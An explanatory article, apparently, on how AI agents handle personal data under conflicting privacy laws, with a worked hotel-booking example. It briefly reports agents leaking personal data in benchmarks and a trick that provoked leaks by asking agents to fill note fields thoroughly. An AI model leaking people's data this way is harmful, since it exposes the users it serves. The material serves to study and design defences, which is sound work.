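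*An LLM-Based Agent for Legal Compliance Assessment* (Alaoui Ismaili and Dessureault, 2026) describes an agent built for Canada and Quebec that scores each text from 0 to 1 and flags any that score 0.80 or lower. The agent judged all 15 texts correctly. The five acceptable texts scored at least 0.90, and the other ten scored at most 0.05. With so few texts, the agent's true accuracy could be as low as 80%.

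The texts were also easy to judge. They were invented government statements, one of which announced a total embargo on medicine exports. Only three of the ten violations involved data protection. The agent used the same general summary of its legal documents every time instead of looking up the relevant provision for each text, so the study can't show that the documents helped. The study acknowledges these limits and proposes testing borderline texts next.

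Models also answer questions about some privacy laws much more accurately than others. In *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?* (2026), three models answered 89% to 93% of questions about the GDPR correctly, but only 29% to 46% of those about Saudi Arabia's data protection law. When they had to cite an article of the Saudi law, they cited the wrong one more than half the time. An operator that has tested its agent only on European law therefore has little evidence of how it would perform under Saudi law.

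### The same message under another law

None of these privacy tests changes the country while keeping the message the same. Guo and colleagues base their labels on seven laws, including the GDPR and HIPAA, but they give each task only one set of labels and never show the agents the laws. Cao and colleagues link unauthorised steps to provisions in the EU, mainland China, Singapore and Hong Kong, but only after the runs. PrivacySkills merges the sensitive categories of four laws into one list. Li and colleagues leave conflicts between laws out of ContextLens.

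The closest test, *CrossLex* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2026), covers other areas of law, such as contracts and employment. It asks models about identical facts under the laws of China, California and Germany. If a 16-year-old buys an online membership, the contract may depend on a guardian's approval in China and Germany, while in California the teenager may be able to cancel it. Models could often pick the right set of three conclusions but then failed to match each one to its jurisdiction. An agent that made this error with personal data would apply one jurisdiction's rule in another, such as China's rule in California.

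A privacy version could start with 40 short messages, such as a customer's request for a refund to her bank account. The wording, tools and recipient would stay the same, and only the facts that determine the law would change. For example, the company and the customer might both be in Lyon, then Chengdu, then Sacramento. Lawyers from each place would decide beforehand what the agent may send and whether it must ask for consent. Only half the runs would name the applicable law, to help show whether an agent that failed didn't know the rule or didn't realise it applied. Some messages would need the same treatment everywhere, to catch agents that change their behaviour without a reason. A second round would translate the messages without changing the law. The score would be based on the agent's tool calls, and a message would count as correct only if the agent handled it properly in all three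 places. Otherwise an agent that always asked for consent would get full marks wherever consent was required.

The translated round matters because models use language as evidence of location. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (2026) reports that the country a model's answer is based on depends partly on the language of the question, and that it can be the wrong country even when the answer is fluent. This would affect users like Ms Lin, who writes in Chinese from Valencia.

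Contextual integrity depends on norms, which can differ between countries even where the law is the same. Goel and Gurevych caution that their labels may not suit every culture. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) compared four models' estimates with survey answers from many societies. The models underestimated the differences between societies in 83% to 93% of the scenarios. The survey wasn't about privacy, but a model that underestimates differences in everyday manners may also misjudge what colleagues in another country expect to know about each other.

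### How far to trust the model

The best argument for relying on a model's judgement is that simpler software can't replace it. Goel and Gurevych tried a separate filter that removed private items from finished messages without knowing the task. Leaks fell from 37.7% to 10.2%, but the share of messages that contained everything they needed fell from 63.3% to 22.5%. Their short instructions reduced leaks almost as much and made the messages more useful. The high leak rates also come from tasks researchers chose because models failed them. These rates don't show how often a busy human assistant would make the same mistakes.

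Even the best agent in Guo and colleagues' test leaked personal data on about a third of the tasks. Some of the most capable models leaked it on nearly all of them, so waiting for better models may not solve the problem. The results also changed with the agent software, the user's availability and the country's law, so an operator can't assume that an agent that behaves well in one setting will behave well in another.

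The case against relying on the model's judgement seems stronger where a disclosure would be serious or permanent, but it doesn't justify ignoring that judgement altogether. An operator can let the model withhold more than the fixed rules require, but never release more than they allow. For Lucía's booking, the gateway would accept only a name, dates and a choice from a list of room features, and the model would decide which of these the hotel needs. The form shouldn't have a box for notes, because one trick Guo and colleagues used to provoke leaks was asking agents to fill in such boxes thoroughly.

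## Acting when the laws disagree

Fixed rules for a gateway are hard to write when two laws treat the same bank account differently. The operator can apply the strictest rule to everyone, apply each person's own law, let the model weigh the case, or have it stop and ask a human.

### Applying the strictest rule to everyone

The best argument for this policy is that the operator needs only one set of rules. The operator doesn't have to find out where anyone lives and can test the agent once for all countries. Much of the work of complying with one law also carries over to others. In *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents*, Kahani, Barati and Addae (2026) describe software that enforces parts of the GDPR on agents. They chose the GDPR partly because its principles recur in the laws of Brazil, California and Canada.

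The policy often works when the agent only has to decide whether to send something. For example, an agent that protects bank account numbers as sensitive everywhere satisfies both Chinese and EU law. But the policy fails when two laws require opposite actions.

Suppose an Irish travel company also runs a booking platform in China. China's E-Commerce Law requires platforms to keep transaction records for at least three years. A customer in Cork books a hotel in Hangzhou through the platform and, a year later, asks the company to erase everything. Deleting the record would break Chinese law, but keeping it may break the GDPR. The GDPR's exception for legal duties doesn't help, because it covers only duties under EU law or a member state's law. The company could argue that it qualifies for a separate exception because it needs the record to defend itself against legal claims, but that exception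 may not cover the whole record for all three years.

Neither rule is stricter, because one gives the customer control over his data and the other preserves evidence of a sale. The same conflict can arise in reverse. The PIPL's exception for legally required records probably covers only retention periods set by Chinese law, so Spain's six-year rule might not qualify.

If an operator asks everyone for consent because the PIPL often requires it, this can cause problems under the GDPR. There, a company that relies on consent must stop processing the data if the person withdraws it, and the European Data Protection Board considers it unfair to ask for consent while relying on another ground. If a customer in Lyon clicks "no" and the hotel gets his name anyway because the booking contract allows it, the operator has misled him.

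Following the strictest rule can also prevent an agent from doing what the user asked. If it deletes "halal" from a booking, it keeps the traveller's religion private, but he gets the wrong breakfast. *LLM-Redactor* (2026) compared a small model's answers to 50 prompts before and after software had replaced the personal details. A judge model preferred the answer to the original prompt 78% of the time, but this doesn't measure how much worse redaction made the answers. In *RedacBench* (2026), redaction that gave strong protection preserved only 37.6% of the non-sensitive information.

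### Applying each person's own law

An operator could instead protect each person under their home country's law. People would get the rights their own legislators chose, and a customer in Osaka wouldn't have to answer consent questions written for Chengdu. The Chinese government similarly backs adapting agents sold abroad to local laws and cultural practices, in item 38 of its May 2026 opinions on agents (translated in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*).

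But local law in that sense means the law of a market, not the law of each customer's country. An Irish company must follow the GDPR even for a customer in Osaka, so an agent that applied only Japanese law to her data would break the GDPR.

One record can also concern several people. A seating plan for a wedding in Lisbon might name guests from six countries, but the caterer needs a single plan. To choose a law for each guest, the agent would also have to find out where each of them lives. The operator should therefore use a person's home or location to add laws to the set it checks, but not to replace the laws that already apply.

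### Letting the model weigh the case

Rules can't anticipate every situation. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) gives the example of a postal address, which may be appropriate to share for a delivery but not in a request for product support. An agent that is allowed to read the address isn't necessarily allowed to send it. A model can tell the two cases apart by reading the whole request.

Before a company reuses data for a new purpose, the GDPR may require it to check that the purpose is compatible with the original one. The opinion piece in National Law Review argues that an agent can't pause for this check in the middle of a task. It calls for compliance controls that work while the agent is running, but doesn't propose leaving the decision to the model.

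*Privacy Conductor* (2026) argues that a model should not decide who ought to receive a document, because the decision would vary as much as the model's answers do. The paper proposes that an accountable authority decide in advance and record the decision in a label, which ordinary code then applies.

This objection is strongest where the law sets a fixed limit. If a regulator asks why a hotel received a customer's ID number, the operator needs to point to a rule and show that the agent followed it. If a fixed label is wrong, the code repeats the error for every customer, but a repeated error is easier to find and correct than one that appears only in some runs.

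Some decisions still require judgement, even with labels and codes. *BodhiPromptShield* (2026) tested several ways of masking data on 200 PrivacyLens tasks and found that an agent given a code instead of a person's name still discloses what that person did.

### Stopping to ask a person

Only the traveller knows whether he minds a hotel learning about his diet. 冀 (2026) argues in *AI智能体的数据授权谁说了算* that a user's clear and specific authorisation should be enough for an agent to act within the user's own accounts, without permission from each app's owner. If a user may tap a button to book a flight, it would be odd if the agent needed the app's permission to tap it for him. 冀 cites an August 2026 ruling in Amazon's case against Perplexity, in which an American appeals court treated the user, not the company behind the agent, as the one accessing Amazon.

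A single blanket authorisation may not match a particular task. Rewording the question also can't extend a user's authority. He generally can't consent for a colleague, and his approval doesn't by itself make an unlawful transfer lawful.

Having the agent ask staff about every tool call is also expensive. Suppose a company takes 2,000 bookings a day and its agent makes eight tool calls for each. If staff spent 30 seconds checking each call, the checks would take 133 hours a day, which is the work of about 17 full-time employees. If the rules required checks on only 5% of the calls, one person could do them in under seven hours.

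Ana Beduschi, a law professor, similarly argues in the University of Exeter's *Agentic AI tests the limits of data protection law, study finds* that as agents become more autonomous, people should move from intervening in individual steps to overseeing the whole system, with the power to adjust or stop it.

### China's opinions on agents

On 8 May 2026, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, published opinions on how agents should develop, together with the country's economic planning agency and its industry ministry. Item 6 divides decisions into those only the user may make, those the agent may make with the user's authorisation, and those the agent may make alone. Users keep the right to know about the agent's autonomous actions and the final say over them. The agent must not exceed what the user has authorised.

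Item 6 calls for clear boundaries between these groups but doesn't assign specific acts to any of them. The opinions don't specify whether an agent may place orders, make payments, delete files or email customers by itself, a question Geopolitechs raises.

The opinions are a policy document, not a statute or a binding ministry regulation. In the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026), an official describes them as a "concrete measure" for carrying out the State Council's "AI+" policy of August 2025. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) calls them guidelines in English. The opinions set no fines or effective date, and many provisions call for ministries and companies to research or develop something. Meng overstates their force in *Innovation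 & Regulation as Inseparable Objectives* by writing that they give companies "enforcement bases".

Following item 6 therefore doesn't guarantee that an operator in China complies with the law, and a regulator would need another legal basis to fine an operator for ignoring it. The law firm Reed Smith names three main statutes on data and security that may apply to agents: the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the PIPL. Meng connects item 6 to the PIPL's rules on automated decisions, which require transparency and fairness and give people a right to refuse some of them. A separate document contains the rules on humanlike AI services, which took effect on 15 July and, according to Chen (2026) in *Are we human?*, led ByteDance and Alibaba to disable custom agents.

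Item 6 may still indicate what future laws will require. China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents* reports that the lawyer Wang Xinrui expects legislation to follow the policy documents. Industry groups have already written more specific rules for their members. *防范AI支付风险，智能体支付应用自律公约落地* (杜, 2026) describes a pact that China's payment industry association issued in August. Members must define what the user has authorised, check the user's identity and intention to pay, and use measures such as transaction caps. They must also notify the association before launching agents that start payments by themselves.

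Item 6 divides decisions between the user and the agent. The table applies that division to a booking agent and adds a last row that falls outside it.

| Who decides | Acts | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The user alone | Letting a hotel know about a religious diet; accepting a company's terms | The agent can't consent in the user's place |
| The agent, with the user's authorisation | Booking within agreed dates and a price limit | The user can set the limits once |
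| The agent alone | Comparing hotels without using personal data; leaving out a detail | The act discloses nothing about the user |
| The operator's staff | Resolving a conflict between laws; approving a new recipient; deleting records permanently | The user can't waive the company's duties |

### A procedure that combines the policies

The operator can combine the four policies by using each for the decisions it suits. Kahani and colleagues show how to put the fixed limits in code. For an online shop, the operator lists the agent's purposes and the data each one needs. Customer support needs an email address and an order number, while marketing needs only the email address. The software links each tool to a purpose and checks every call before it goes out. It then forwards the call, removes data the purpose doesn't need, or blocks the call. If a customer writes that he agreed to marketing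 yesterday, the software ignores the claim, because only the shop's consent system can record consent.

The software blocked every attack in tests when it had perfect labels for the data. When the researchers introduced errors into 10% of the labels, up to 12% of attacks succeeded and the false-positive rate reached as high as 16%. Many detectors miss far more than 10% of personal data, so an operator should expect worse results unless its detector is unusually good.

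The code also needs a record of what the agent has already done. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) proposes rules based on which agent is acting, its earlier steps, its proposed next action and the state of the organisation. An email to a hotel may be harmless by itself but need a closer check if the agent has just opened a folder of passport scans.

The following procedure uses these ideas and adds the conflicts between countries.

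1. The code loads every law that might apply, based on the operator's own facts and what it knows about the people involved. It removes a law only when a fact rules that law out.
2. A detector on the operator's machines labels each item with its type and the person it concerns. The vault then replaces the real values with codes.
3. The agent proposes an act. The code looks up the purpose and recipient in lists that the operator has approved.
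4. The code removes any item that the purpose doesn't need or that any remaining law forbids the agent to send. It then collects the conditions that the laws set for the other items, such as consent.
5. If one law requires an act that another forbids, the code holds the act and refers the conflict to the operator's staff.
6. The model decides which of the permitted items this recipient needs. It may leave items out but can't restore anything that the code removed.
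7. If a condition is missing, the agent asks the person who can meet it. The question names the recipient, the data and the purpose.
8. If the code doesn't recognise an item, a recipient or the applicable law, it sends nothing that depends on the missing answer outside the company. The agent continues with the rest of the task.
9. The code logs the decision, the laws it checked, the version of the rules, the reason and any approval, using codes in place of real values.

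The fourth step can be written as two formulas for *n* possible laws:

Items the agent may send = Needed ∩ Allowed₁ ∩ … ∩ Allowedₙ

Conditions = Conditions₁ ∪ … ∪ Conditionsₙ

The first keeps only the items that the purpose needs and every law allows. The second combines all the laws' conditions. This is the strictest-rule policy, limited to disclosures, where it usually works. The fifth step handles cases such as the customer in Cork. Staff there could keep one locked copy of what the E-Commerce Law requires and delete everything else. This would reduce the legal conflict to a single record that the agent can't open, though it wouldn't fully resolve it.

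When the agent applies a fixed limit, it can log the rule number as the reason. For the model's own choices, the operator should give it a short list of reasons to pick from instead of asking it to write its own explanation. Software can also check the agent's behaviour against the company's privacy policy. *AudAgent* (2025) turns a written policy into rules and alerts the user when the agent appears to break them. It finds personal data with a tool based on Presidio, so an operator outside the English-speaking world should test that tool first.

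### One message from Shanghai

Ma Jun lives in Shanghai and writes to an Irish booking company that advertises in China. The company's agent uses a model hosted in the United States. Ma Jun asks for a twin room in Galway for himself and his 13-year-old niece, Yue, for two nights from 12 March, with a halal breakfast. He includes his Chinese ID number in case the hotel wants it, and a bank account number for refunds.

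The GDPR applies because the company is in Ireland, and the PIPL applies because the company serves people in China. The detector and the vault process the message before it reaches the model. In the version the model receives, PERSON-1 wants a twin room in Galway on those dates for himself and PERSON-2, with MEAL-1, and refunds go to ACCOUNT-1. Ordinary software can look up which hotels offer the meal, so the model doesn't need a description of it.

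| In the message | Model | Hotel | Memory | Log | Why |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| His name | PERSON-1 | "Ma Jun" | Nothing | PERSON-1 | The hotel needs a name to hold the room |
| Chinese ID number | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | "ID number deleted" | The booking doesn't need it |
| Bank account | ACCOUNT-1 | Nothing | Nothing | ACCOUNT-1 | Only the payment company needs the number |
| Halal breakfast | MEAL-1 | "One halal breakfast each day", if he agrees | Nothing, unless he asks the agent to remember it | MEAL-1 and his consent | It suggests his religion, which both laws treat as sensitive |
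| Niece aged 13 | PERSON-2 | "One child", if her parent agrees | Nothing | PERSON-2 and the parent's consent | The PIPL treats all data about children under 14 as sensitive |

The company deletes the ID number instead of keeping it in case it becomes useful, because the hotel can ask to see an identity document at the desk if it needs one. The model could have sent Yue's name, which the hotel might accept, but booking a twin room for an adult and a child doesn't require it. The operator still needs a lawful way to send the coded prompt to the United States, because Chinese law applies to the data even after it is coded.

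The agent then asks Ma Jun whether it may tell the Galway hotel that he wants halal breakfasts. With one well-written question, it can obtain both the explicit consent the GDPR requires and the separate consent the PIPL requires. The agent also asks whether he is Yue's parent or guardian. He isn't, so it gives him a link to forward to her mother, and the company doesn't have to collect the mother's phone number.

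Meanwhile, the agent can reserve the twin room in his name without mentioning Yue. The company already has her name because he put it in the message. It can keep the name locked in the vault and delete it if her mother refuses or doesn't reply by a set date.

If Ma Jun had also included a number that the detector couldn't classify, the procedure would by default keep it in the vault, give the model only UNKNOWN-1, and let the booking go ahead without the number. The agent would ask him about the number only if a later step needed it.

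A log entry for the meal might read "09:14, hotel, MEAL-1, sent, explicit consent (GDPR), separate consent (PIPL), rules of 1 December".

### The same message from Sacramento

Suppose that Ma Jun and Yue live in Sacramento and he sends the same message from there, with the same Chinese ID number and bank account. The PIPL no longer applies, because neither the travellers nor their data are in China. The GDPR still applies, and so does the CCPA if the company meets its conditions.

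| Cell | From Shanghai | From Sacramento |
|---|---|---|
| Hotel, niece | "One child", if her parent agrees | "One child", without waiting |
| Log, niece | PERSON-2 and the parent's consent | PERSON-2; no consent required |
| Log, halal breakfast | Consent under the GDPR and the PIPL | Consent under the GDPR |

Moving the traveller leaves the other 17 of the 20 cells the same, because most of the table depends on what each recipient needs. If the company knows a child is 13, California treats the child's data as sensitive but doesn't require a parent's consent to use it for a hotel booking. The agent still doesn't share the ID number, because the booking doesn't need it in either case.

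Moving the company as well would affect the halal request more. If the company were in Sacramento and didn't offer its services to people in the EU, the GDPR would no longer cover its agent, though it would still cover the hotel in Galway. The agent could then send the meal request and save it in memory without asking for consent, as long as the company used it only to arrange the traveler's meals. The operator might still choose to have the agent ask, since the traveler may not expect a booking site to remember his diet.
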